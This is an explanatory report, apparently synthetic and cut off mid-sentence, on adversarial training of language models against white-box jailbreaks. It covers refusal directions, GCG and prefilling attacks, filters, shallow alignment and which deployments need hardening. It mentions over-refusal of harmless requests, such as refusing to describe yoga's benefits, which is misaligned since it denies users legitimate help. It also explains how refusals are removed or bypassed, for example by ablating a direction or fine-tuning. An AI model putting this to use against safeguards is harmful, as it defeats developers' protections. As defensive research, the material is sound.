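# Adversarial training of language models against white-box jailbreaks, and what it costs in benign performance

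## Background: white-box jailbreaks and the idea of adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches a machine-learning model to withstand inputs chosen to make it fail. During training, an algorithm searches for inputs that cause the current model to fail, and the model then trains on them. Researchers first developed the method for image classifiers and more recently applied it to large language models, the systems behind chat assistants. In language models, the aim is to prevent jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model produce content its developers trained it to refuse.

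The hardest attacker to defend against is the white-box attacker, who can read the model's weights (the numbers adjusted during training), internal activations and gradients. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do this. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, put the best open models only several months behind the best closed ones, so it matters a good deal whether refusals can withstand white-box attacks. Hardening a model can also reduce its benign performance, meaning its capability on ordinary tasks and its willingness to answer harmless requests. Most papers call this utility, and they call the refusal of harmless requests over-refusal.

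### From text to activations, and how a model comes to refuse

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token enters the model as an embedding, a vector that typically has a few thousand entries. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector by adding the output of attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a small network that processes each position separately. The vector at any point in the stack is called a hidden activation. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. One token is selected and appended to the text, and the process repeats.

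The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Attackers try to raise this probability for harmful answers, and defenders try to lower it. Ordinary calculus applies to everything after the choice of tokens, so a computer can work out how much the probability of a target answer would change if any weight, activation or embedding moved slightly. These rates of change are called gradients. A developer uses them to adjust the weights, and an attacker can use the same kind of gradient to adjust the input.

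Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests late in its development, once it can already hold a conversation. They fine-tune it on examples of refusals or use preference learning, which shifts it toward the answers that people or another model rated higher. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) describes the usual result as a refusal mechanism, in which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines it. Here, "refusal training" means this process without any attacks optimised against the model.

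The process leaves a fairly simple structure inside the model. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They averaged the hidden activations over a set of harmful instructions and subtracted the average over harmless ones to get the refusal direction. The models largely stopped refusing when this direction was removed from their activations, and they refused even harmless requests when it was added. For example, one model declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

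A later paper, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026), computed separate refusal directions for 11 sets of prompts, which ranged from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. The directions differed a lot, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means identical, 0 perpendicular). Yet pushing the model along any of them had nearly the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. With the safety direction removed, the model still refused requests unrelated to safety at rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5. In models that write out their reasoning before they answer, refusal also depends partly on the reasoning text. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that this text partly counteracts a shift in the activations unless the model is allowed to rewrite it.

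"A single direction" is therefore too simple a description of refusal. Still, refusal of harmful requests depends heavily on internal quantities that a person with the weights can access, and crudely pushing a model toward refusal makes it refuse harmless requests too. Both points matter for adversarial training.

### Four levels of access

What an attacker can do to a model depends on what they can touch. Four levels are enough for most purposes.

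| Level | What the attacker does | White-box? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Querying | Sends text and reads the answers | No |
| 2. Gradient-guided text | Reads weights, activations and gradients to choose better text; runs the model unaltered | Yes, but changes neither activations nor weights |
| 3. Embeddings or activations | Alters the vectors inside the model while it runs | Yes, and changes embeddings or activations |
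| 4. Weights | Fine-tunes, prunes or edits the model itself | Yes, and changes weights |

The scheme follows how Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) classify attacks in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They group the first two levels as input-space attacks and the other two as model tampering.

These levels overlap somewhat. Someone who can only query a closed model can optimise text on an open one, and that text may also work on the closed model. Some companies also let customers fine-tune closed models through an online service, which amounts to a supervised form of level four.

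Level two is unusual because hardly any real attacker is confined to it. Anyone who has the weights to compute gradients can also alter the activations or fine-tune the model. Testing at level two is still a useful stress test of what text alone can do, which is what the operator of a closed service wants to know, but it does not reliably predict what happens after the weights are public.

The literature uses "white-box" for both situations. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreaks and defences by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), defines white-box attackers as having full access to parameters, gradients and architecture. It also assumes that they do not fine-tune the model or write the opening of its answer, which leaves attackers who optimise prompts. Hossain and colleagues use "full white-box access" to include changing both weights and internal representations. They also note that HarmBench, the most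 common test suite in this field, is confined to attacks made through prompts, although Mazeika and colleagues describe some of those attacks as white-box. A model described as "robust to white-box attacks" may therefore have been tested only up to level two.

According to Che and colleagues, Meta's reported safety testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3 before release also left out tampering, although anyone could download and modify both models.

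*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) explains that researchers had mostly ignored attacks on embeddings because closed services accept only text and a perturbation computed for one model does not carry over to another. Neither limitation protects an open model, and the paper reports that embedding attacks on open models are considerably more powerful than text attacks.

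### The min-max formula

The standard statement of adversarial training comes from image recognition. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

θ stands for the model's weights, x for an input drawn from the data D, and y for its correct label. L is the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse. The perturbation δ is the attacker's change to the input, and S is the set of allowed changes, for example those that alter no pixel by more than a fixed amount. The inner maximisation finds the allowed change that most increases the loss for the current weights. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss under that change. In practice, training alternates between the two as an inner and an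 outer loop.

The formula is attractive because of what success would mean. If the loss stays small for every perturbation in S, then no attack within S works, including attacks nobody has invented. The catch is that nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it by projected gradient descent:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\big)$$

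Each step moves every coordinate by a fixed amount α in whichever direction raises the loss. If the result falls outside the allowed set, the projection Π moves it back to the nearest allowed point. A variant that uses less compute takes a single large step.

A classifier with two features illustrates the method. It labels a request harmful when the score s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive, and its weights are (2, −1). A harmful request with features (1, 0.5) scores 1.5, so the classifier labels it correctly, and the loss ln(1 + e⁻ˢ) is 0.20. The attacker may change each feature by at most 0.6 and searches in steps of 0.4.

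Since w₁ is positive and w₂ is negative, the loss rises when x₁ decreases and x₂ increases. The first step goes to (0.6, 0.9), where the score is 0.3 and the loss is 0.55. The second step would reach (0.2, 1.3), which is outside the box, so the projection moves it back to (0.4, 1.1). The score is now −0.3 and the loss is 0.85, so the classifier labels the harmful request harmless. Further steps return to the same corner, so the inner search ends there.

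In the outer step, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, taken at the perturbed point, is −0.574 × (0.4, 1.1). Subtracting it with a learning rate of 1 gives new weights of about (2.23, −0.37). The table compares this update with an ordinary training step on the unperturbed request. The last column shows the score of a harmless request at (0.2, 1), which should be negative.

| Weights | Harmful request, clean | Harmful request, worst case | Harmless request |
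|---|---|---|---|
| Start: (2, −1) | 1.50 | −0.30 | −0.60 |
| After an ordinary step: (2.18, −0.91) | 1.73 | −0.13 | −0.47 |
| After an adversarial step: (2.23, −0.37) | 2.05 | 0.49 | 0.08 |

The ordinary step raises the clean score, but the attack still succeeds. After the adversarial step the attack fails, because even the worst corner of the box scores above zero. This comes mostly from shrinking the weight on the second feature. The harmless request depended on that feature, so its score turns positive and the classifier rejects it. The example illustrates the trade-off between robustness and benign performance, though one large step on one example exaggerates the effect, and real training mixes in benign data that would pull the weight back.

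The loss surface of a real network is far bumpier than this, so the inner search may miss the worst points. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, so they conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. This is encouraging evidence but not proof, and they acknowledged that isolated worse points could exist. Against the strongest attacks in the study, their best trained network for handwritten digits kept more than 89% accuracy, and the one for small colour photographs kept 46%.

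### Why text is harder than images

Two features of the image problem disappear when the model is a language model.

The first is that inputs can change by small amounts. Tokens are discrete, so an attacker can't move one slightly towards another the way they can make a pixel slightly brighter. They can use a gradient to find promising replacements, but then have to test them. There are also far too many possible strings to search exhaustively. Che and colleagues note that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ strings of 20 tokens, far more than there are particles in the known universe. Mazeika and colleagues needed about 20 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor to optimise one attack on a model with 7 billion parameters, which is very slow for an inner loop when training requires thousands of attacks.

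One solution is to perturb the embeddings, which are ordinary vectors and allow gradient steps again. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) does this by letting each token's embedding move within a small ball. The perturbed vectors generally match no token, so experiments are needed to test whether resistance to them carries over to attacks made of real text.

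The set S is also harder to justify for jailbreaks than for images, where it limits δ so that the altered picture still looks like the original. Mazeika and colleagues stress that a jailbreaker works under no such limit, because any input that yields the harmful answer will do, however little it resembles the original request. Trainers use a ball around an embedding for convenience, but an attacker at level three can step outside it, where the guarantee that made the min-max formula attractive no longer applies.

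Second, language models lack a single correct output for each input. An image of a cat has one right label, and an attacker succeeds by making that label less likely, whereas a harmful request has countless acceptable refusals and countless harmful answers. Attacks on language models are therefore usually targeted, meaning the inner search looks for the perturbation that makes a particular harmful answer most probable. *MixAT* (2025) points out that training against that one answer is insufficient, because the set of possible outputs is unbounded and the model could produce a different harmful answer. The usual training loss raises the probability of a safe answer, lowers that of a harmful one, and includes a term to preserve behaviour on benign data.

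### Counting successes

With no label to compare against, someone has to decide whether an answer counts as harmful. In practice a second model acts as judge. If the judge returns c = 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the attack success rate over N harmful requests is

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i$$

or in words, the share of harmful requests for which one attack obtains a harmful answer. The number is more fragile than it looks. Under the word-matching methods of earlier papers, Mazeika and colleagues found, the length of the answer the model was allowed to generate could shift the rate by up to 30%. They fixed the length at 512 tokens and trained a judge that agreed with human labels about 93% of the time. Their judge counts a clear attempt as a success even if, say, the code in the answer contains errors. That keeps a model's incompetence from passing as safety.

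An attacker can try several attacks, so the success rate of any one of them can understate the risk. *MixAT* therefore reports the share of harmful requests broken by at least one attack in a set. It calls this the "at least one" rate (ALO-ASR), and this report calls it the combined attack success rate. Suppose there are five requests and two attacks.

| | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Request 4 | Request 5 | Rate |
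|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | broken | broken | held | held | held | 40% |
| Attack B | held | held | broken | broken | held | 40% |
| At least one | broken | broken | broken | broken | held | 80% |

If both attacks had broken the same two requests, the combined rate would have been 40%. An average of the attacks' success rates doesn't show this overlap. One comparison in *MixAT* tested a Llama 3 model, adversarially trained on embeddings, against plain harmful requests and six kinds of attack. The seven success rates average about 23%, but the combined rate was 82.5%. Adding an attack to the set can raise the combined rate but never lower it, so two combined rates are comparable only if they come from the same attacks.

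The harmful requests usually come from HarmBench, which contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 purely textual, in categories such as cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, and misinformation. Many papers run only a small part of it to save computing time. *MixAT* and Xhonneux and colleagues used 40 requests for their main results, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points of the result.

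A standard attack in these tests is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). It adds a suffix to a harmful request, using gradients to choose tokens that are meant to make a harmful answer more probable. GCG is a level-two attack because it needs the model's weights to compute gradients but changes nothing inside the model.

Three other benchmarks measure what the hardened model can still do. MMLU tests knowledge with a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. MT-Bench scores longer written answers out of ten, so it also detects damage to fluency and instruction following. XSTest measures over-refusal with 250 harmless requests, many phrased to look dangerous. Some papers report the share of these requests that the model answers and others the share it refuses, so a high XSTest figure can mean either little over-refusal or a lot.

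## Whether filters and refusal training are enough when the attacker has the weights

Adversarial training takes a lot of compute and can reduce benign performance, so it is worth first checking whether a defence with smaller drawbacks would be enough. Most chat models already have refusal training. An operator can also add an external defence, meaning a filter, prompt or decoding rule that is applied while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. Both are weak against an attacker who has the weights, but for different reasons, and those reasons determine which deployments do not need adversarial training.

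### External defences

Xu and colleagues sort defences by where they act: input filters, instructions in the system prompt (standing text that the operator places before the user's), fine-tuning, decoding control, and output filters. Only fine-tuning changes the weights, so the rest are external to the model.

1. An external defence protects only the copies of a model that run with it.
2. Whoever runs open weights decides what runs with them, and can leave the defence out.
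3. Even where the defence stays in place, an attacker who can read its parameters can search for an input that passes the defence and jailbreaks the model at the same time.

The first two premises are close to truisms, but there is a measurement of how much they can matter. Arditi and colleagues edited the weights of several chat models to remove the refusal direction, then tested them with and without their default system prompts. With the prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines, the edited Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters gave harmful answers to 22.6% of requests. Without it, the figure was 79.9%. For the version with 70 billion parameters the two figures were 4.4% and 62.9%. An evaluation that kept the default prompt would have made these models look fairly safe, and deleting a prompt takes no skill. (The prompt made little difference to the Qwen models in the same test.)

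The third premise is an empirical claim. It depends on how good the attacker's search is, and the early evidence went against it.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tried several simple defences against GCG, the suffix attack described above. One was a perplexity filter. GCG suffixes tend to be gibberish, and a language model assigns gibberish a very low probability. The filter therefore lets a prompt of n tokens through only if

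$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}) < T$$

where p is the probability the model gives each token after the ones before it, and T is a threshold. Averaging over the whole prompt has an obvious weakness. Take 40 readable tokens with probability 0.1 each, followed by 10 gibberish tokens with probability 0.0001. The readable part averages 2.3 and the gibberish 9.2, but the whole prompt averages only 3.7, which might pass. A windowed filter avoids this by checking short stretches separately, so it would see the 9.2.

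Jain and colleagues set the threshold just high enough to admit every plain harmful request in their test set. Both versions of the filter then caught practically all GCG prompts on five open models. They went on to give the attacker full knowledge of the filter, which turns it into one more term in the attacker's loss:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{target}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{perplexity}}$$

The first term rewards a harmful answer, the second rewards readable text, and α sets the balance between them. Gradient descent couldn't satisfy both terms here, although it normally can against an image classifier. As α rose, the attack soon did no better than an unmodified harmful request. At the largest useful α, the prompts nearly always passed the plain filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one. A better-tuned variant raised this to 32%. The windowed filter therefore blocked most of the attack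 prompts in a white-box test, but it also flagged about one in ten harmless prompts.

Paraphrasing, in which a second model rewrites the prompt before the first one answers it to try to destroy the adversarial suffix, did worse. Against an attacker who ignored the defence, it cut GCG's success on the open model Vicuna from 79% to 5%, the same rate as for requests with no attack. But when Jain and colleagues used an open model as the paraphraser and let the attacker compute gradients through it, they found a prompt that it "paraphrased" into the exact adversarial text. They gave only one such example, which shows that the defence can fail but not how often.

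On this evidence, the windowed filter worked because text optimisers were weak in 2023. Jain and colleagues recognised this, and warned that the weakness might or might not disappear quickly. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defences with attacks fitted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The early success of perplexity filtering is therefore a poor guide to how well a filter will withstand a determined attacker who can read it.

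### Secrecy and cost as replies

A provider that keeps its weights private controls what runs, and its users can't remove its filters or read the filters' parameters. Jain and colleagues argue that this is the normal situation in industry, and that researchers should treat white-box robustness as "an aspirational goal". They point out that Apple's Face ID and YouTube's Content ID owe much of their security to secret model parameters. A closed provider can also use suspicious prompts to identify malicious users and change a filter after someone defeats it, neither of which is possible once the weights are on other people's computers.

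One argument against hardening open models is that it achieves little, because many other open models have no refusal training at all and an attacker with the weights of one that does can fine-tune the refusals away. This argument has some force, but how much depends on whether the unprotected models are as capable as the protected one. If the best open model refuses robustly and the alternatives are a year behind it, an attacker is left with a less capable model.

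The other reply is that layers make attacks require more computation. Jain and colleagues say GCG already needs five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image classifiers, and they think a defence that increases this much further has practical value. A layer can also help in unplanned ways. In the paraphrasing test, the second model sometimes refused to rewrite a harmful request, so the attacker had to get past two models' refusals.

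Multiplying the failure rates of the model and the filter can underestimate how many attacks beat both, because an adaptive attacker looks for inputs on which both fail. If half of the attacks beat the model and a tenth beat the filter, a twentieth would beat both only if the failures were independent. Nasr and colleagues also object to counting a modest computational burden on the attacker as security. They distinguish cryptographic difficulty from a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day.

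The cost of an attack matters most when the attacker has to pay it for every request. An attacker with open weights can pay once to remove refusal from the model. Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost of doing this to a model with 70 billion parameters at under five dollars, after which anyone can copy the edited version. Making text attacks a thousand times more expensive would not raise that cost.

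### A filter that reports resisting a white-box attacker

A recent defence appears to contradict the case against filters more directly. *Reactivating Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SENTINEL, which monitors a model as it writes and stops it if the request looks harmful. SENTINEL relies on the idea that a successful answer reveals the real request, even if the jailbreak disguised it. For example, a prompt may ask for a poem while the model writes instructions for a bomb.

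SENTINEL uses the model's hidden activations to find short stretches of the prompt that match short stretches of the answer in meaning. It keeps the tokens that matter most to the match and discards the rest, which should remove most of the disguise. It then runs the remaining text through the model and measures how far the activation points along the refusal direction. If the average score is more than two standard deviations above the mean for harmless prompts, generation stops and the user gets a refusal.

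Chen and colleagues then tested an attacker with full white-box access to the model. The attacker appends 20 free vectors to the prompt's embeddings, so it works at level three. Its loss has one term that rewards a compliant answer and another that pushes the tokens carrying the harmful intent below the irrelevant ones in SENTINEL's ranking. The table gives attack success rates on Vicuna, the only model in this test. The AutoDAN and GPT-Fuzz attacks wrap the request in longer text.

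| Attack | No defence | SENTINEL, ordinary attack | SENTINEL, adaptive: compliant opening only | SENTINEL, adaptive: opening plus harmful topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 81.7% | 6.0% | 3.0% | 4.3% |
| AutoDAN | 84.7% | 2.7% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-Fuzz | 39.7% | 4.3% | 3.7% | 4.7% |

Chen and colleagues attribute the low figures to a dilemma for the attacker. Optimizing only for a compliant opening confused the matching step, but the answers drifted off topic or into gibberish. Adding the harmful topic to the loss made the answers reveal the intent, and SENTINEL caught them.

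The dilemma is plausible, but the attacker in this test was not very strong. The adaptive version of GCG had a success rate of at most 4.3%, compared with 6.0% for the ordinary version. An attacker who knows the defence can always fall back on the ordinary attack, so knowing the defence should never lower the success rate. When it does, the most likely explanation is that the search went badly. In this test, the adaptive search failed to improve even with the advantage of working on embeddings.

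The adaptive attack also targeted the wrong part of the defence. Its loss targets the matching step, but the decision to stop depends on the refusal-direction score, which the loss does not include. There is reason to think that score is vulnerable, since in Chen and colleagues' own comparison many jailbreaks score about the same as harmless prompts without the matching step. SENTINEL may still be a good filter for an operator who can enforce it. But the test does not establish that it would survive an attacker who optimised against all of it, and someone with a copy of the weights would run the model without it.

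### Refusal training covers the prompts it saw

Refusal training does change the weights, so an attacker can't remove it by deleting a file. The objection is that a small change can still make the model comply instead of refusing.

One weakness of ordinary refusal training is that it minimises the average loss over a set of harmful requests, without the inner maximisation in the min-max formula. The model learns to refuse the requests in that set, but the loss doesn't penalise a harmful answer to a slightly different prompt outside it. Whether the model refuses that prompt depends on how well the training generalises.

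Generating GCG attacks during adversarial training took too much compute, so Jain and colleagues instead mixed harmful prompts written by human testers into the fine-tuning data of Alpaca, an open model. The success rate fell from 95% to 89% for plain harmful requests, and from 96% to 95% for GCG attacks. They also tested a defence that splits words into unusual pieces before the model processes them, which leaves the meaning intact. It weakened GCG, but it also raised Vicuna's compliance with plain harmful requests from 6% to 11%. Jain and colleagues took this to mean that refusal training works less well when the tokenisation is unfamiliar.

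Later work on stronger models found similar results. In *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025) gave three models extra refusal training on ordinary harmful requests. They compared this training with their own method, which trains a model to work out the intent behind a request before answering. The table shows part of their results on 100 harmful requests. In the PAIR attack, another language model keeps rewriting the request until it works. "Optimised template" combines a hand-written prompt with an automatically chosen suffix. In prefilling, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer.

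| Model | Attack | No added training | More refusal training | Intent training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | PAIR | 88% | 98% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Optimised template | 90% | 92% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prefilling | 41% | 23% | 3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | PAIR | 99% | 100% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Optimised template | 99% | 94% | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Prefilling | 56% | 61% | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | PAIR | 98% | 96% | 40% |
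| GPT-4.1 mini | Optimised template | 63% | 48% | 0% |

More refusal training barely changed PAIR's success rate, and sometimes increased it. All three models had refused every one of these requests when asked plainly. Training a model on more examples of what it already refuses can't teach it much about harmful prompts it fails to detect.

### Refusal training acts mostly on the first few tokens

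Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that refusal training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer, a weakness they call shallow safety alignment.

A developer can make a harmful answer unlikely by suppressing any part of it, because the answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose we split a harmful answer into its opening and the rest. The two hypothetical models below are equally unlikely to produce it.

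| Model | Probability of the harmful opening | Probability of the rest, given the opening | Probability of the whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.0006 |
| Deep | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.0006 |

An ordinary safety test doesn't distinguish these models. But if an attacker gets a harmful answer started by any means, the shallow model continues it 60% of the time and the deep model 2% of the time.

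Several findings suggest that real models resemble the shallow one. On a set of 330 harmful requests, Llama 2 7B Chat began its answer with one of two stock phrases 96.1% of the time. Qi and colleagues then took the base model, which had no safety training, and started its answers with a refusal phrase. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. Base models evidently learn from ordinary text that refusals tend to continue once begun. Safety training could get most of its effect just by making those first words likely.

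Qi and colleagues fed both models the same harmful answers and compared their predictions at each position. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The divergence was large over the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. This implies that safety training protects less once a harmful answer has begun, and prefilling confirmed it. The safety-trained Llama 2 model gave harmful answers 42.1% of the time when 5 tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, and 57.0% of the time with 40 tokens.

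Refusal training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, partly because of the examples it uses. People who write example answers don't start to explain a crime and then refuse halfway through. In preference learning, the model trains on its own answers, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening for the training to penalise. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that when the early tokens of an answer largely determine the later ones, changing the weights has little effect on the later tokens' probabilities, so the gradients there are small. Gradient descent therefore mainly changes the probabilities of the early tokens, whichever alignment objective the developer uses.

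This shortens a white-box attacker's task. The attacker may only need to find a perturbation that makes a compliant opening likely, rather than one that makes every token of a long harmful answer likely, because the model tends to continue from that opening. Qi and colleagues note that GCG optimises for exactly this kind of opening.

Fine-tuning exploits this too. A safety-trained model's loss on a harmful answer is highest at the first few tokens, so the gradients are largest there and fine-tuning removes the refusals first. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six gradient steps.

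#### Making refusals deeper

Shallowness isn't inevitable. Qi and colleagues built 256 training examples in which a harmful answer begins and then breaks off into a refusal. With x for the request, h for the harmful answer and r for the refusal, they minimised

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

Here $h_{\le k}$ is the first k tokens of the harmful answer. Half the time k was zero, which gives ordinary refusal training, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The second term trained the model to keep giving its old answers y′ to harmless instructions x′. The weight α was 0.2.

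| Attack on Llama 2 7B Chat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, first set of requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, second set of requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |

Prefilling nearly stopped working, but GCG still succeeded on almost a fifth of the requests. This is roughly what one would expect, because the model was trained on harmful openings drawn at random from a fixed set. The training left out the inner loop of adversarial training, which searches for the worst-case perturbation.

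Newer methods affect the model's output deeper into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), which trains in stages, measures how strongly safety training suppresses each token of an unsafe answer. Between positions 20 and 100, the average difference in log probability from the unaligned model was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for a baseline. If the logarithms are natural, a typical unsafe token became about 8,000 times less likely than in the unaligned model, instead of about 27 times. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a method for models that reason before they answer, also reports changes that persist throughout the output on harmful requests, with little change on general ones. Not all refusal training in 2026 is shallow, then, although *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models that way.

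Models also seem to represent harm further into an answer than their behaviour suggests. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and reads the activations there. Harmful and harmless answers become easier to separate as they get longer. An operator can use this signal to stop generation, but this is another external defence with the same limits.

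### Refusal depends on a few internal quantities

The refusal direction suggests that even deep refusals have a narrow source inside the model, which would make them easier to remove. Suppose a model refuses whenever its activation, projected onto one direction, has a value s above some threshold τ. The shortest change that stops the refusal is a step of length s − τ back along that direction. The attacker doesn't need to change the activation's other dimensions, of which there may be thousands.

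Now suppose the model refuses if any one of k perpendicular projections exceeds τ, and that a harmful request brings all of them to s. The attacker has to lower every one, and the shortest change has length

$$\sqrt{k}\,(s-\tau)$$

With 16 such signals, the attacker has to go four times as far. Real models have no clean threshold like this, and the separate refusal directions researchers have found overlap heavily in their effects. But the example shows roughly what it means to say that refusal training leaves the attacker only a short distance to go.

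An attacker who can edit activations can remove a model's refusal direction with little loss of general capability. Arditi and colleagues found that removing it from Llama 3 70B changed the model's MMLU score from 79.9% to 79.8%. But scores on TruthfulQA, which covers misinformation and stereotypes, fell consistently across models.

An attacker who can only change the prompt has to find text that suppresses the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues compared a suffix that jailbreaks a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters to random suffixes of the same length, using 128 harmful requests. With a random suffix, the activation still pointed strongly along the refusal direction, but with the adversarial suffix it looked much like the activation for a harmless request. The attention heads that contribute most to the direction had shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. Text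 and activation attacks can therefore both work by suppressing the refusal direction, which gives some reason to hope that training against one will help against the other. However, the experiment covered only one suffix on one small model, and Arditi and colleagues say that it doesn't amount to a full explanation.

Other researchers have looked for the individual neurons involved, where a neuron is one unit of the small network in each layer. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) compared models before and after preference training for safety. Copying the activations of about 20,000 neurons (3% to 6% of the total) from the trained model into the earlier one recovered over 90% of the trained model's safety performance, while random sets of the same size did significantly worse. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) identifies safety neurons by how much they add along the refusal direction.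 It argues that these neurons must be strengthening a signal that attention has already brought in, because a neuron processes only one token position at a time and can't detect which part of a prompt is harmful.

Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026), in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, report that refusal can depend on a single neuron in seven open models with between 1.7 and 70 billion parameters. This doesn't contradict the figure of 20,000, because the experiments test different things. Even if reproducing a behaviour takes many parts working together, breaking one of them may be enough to stop it.

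These results come from open models, and the largest closed models may differ. For open models, they are stronger evidence against refusal training than the shallow-alignment results. A developer can deepen refusals by adding training examples, but if the deeper refusals still rely on the same direction, the same edit removes them. Some versions of adversarial training therefore remove the refusal direction during training, so that the model has to learn to refuse without it.

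### Reasoning before answering

A model that works out the purpose of a request before answering may notice a harmful request in disguise. The table of Yeo and colleagues' results shows that this can help a lot. They used only 100 adversarial prompts and 500 harmless ones, with statements of intent written by a larger model.

The benefit varies by model. The optimised template still jailbroke Qwen on 49% of requests, compared with 7% for Llama. The success rates also count only answers that the judge gave the maximum harmfulness score of ten. PAIR succeeded on 40% of requests to the trained GPT-4.1 mini, but the average score was 6.5, so many of the answers counted as failures must have been partly harmful.

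Yeo and colleagues say their method's robustness does not extend to attackers with full access to the weights. The method also relies on a marker, added to each request at inference time, that prompts the model to state the intent first, and anyone running the weights can omit that marker. *ShallowDefend* has a similar weakness. It trains a model to write an assessment of the request and then a decision, which determines what follows. This removes the fragile refusal phrase at the start of the answer, but the assessment and decision are still output text, which whoever runs the model can control.

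The training did change the models internally, since removing the refusal direction from an intent-trained model produced far fewer jailbreaks than removing it from the original. A cruder edit still jailbroke the intent-trained models on many requests, but it did more damage to their capabilities. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, it lowered the intent-trained Llama model's score from 70.3% to 60.7%, though the intent-trained Qwen model fell only from 69.7% to 66.7%. The original Llama model could be jailbroken with a gentler edit, which raised its score from 70.7% to 74.3%. These results give some support to the view that layered defenses make attacks harder even when the attacker has the weights, but the attacker keeps most of the capability and may have gentler methods that nobody has tried on these models.

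### Which deployments need a robust model

The choice of defence depends more on which of an attacker's changes reach the running model than on how dangerous the attacker is. An operator should list what outsiders can change and check whether each defence would remain in place after those changes.

| Deployment | What an attacker can do | Are filters and refusal training enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model, text only | Send text, including text optimised on other models | They can be, if adaptive testing supports it |
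| Open model that an operator runs for its own users | Optimise text on a downloaded copy, then send it | Only if strong filters stay in place and their parameters stay secret |
| Closed model whose users can write the start of an answer | Skip the usual refusal tokens | Only with deeper refusal training or a reliable output filter |
| Closed model that customers can fine-tune | Train on harmful examples through the service | Only with limits on fine-tuning and filters afterwards |
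| Weights that outsiders hold | Change the prompt, filters, activations and weights | No |

For a closed text service, it makes sense to enforce the filters first and add adversarial training if adaptive attacks still get through. The operator shouldn't rely on a published attack success rate near zero, because Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to bypass 12 defences, most of which had originally reported such rates.

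An operator who hosts an open model controls the filters, but attackers can download the same model and compute gradients on their own copy. This is a realistic case of an attacker confined to level two, because only text reaches the operator's running copy. If the filter is also public, attackers can optimise their text against both the model and the filter, and the model then needs to resist that text by itself.

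Fine-tuning services have an option that open models lack, because the provider chooses the training loss. Qi and colleagues designed one that makes the first five tokens hard to change. It multiplies the usual gradient at position t by

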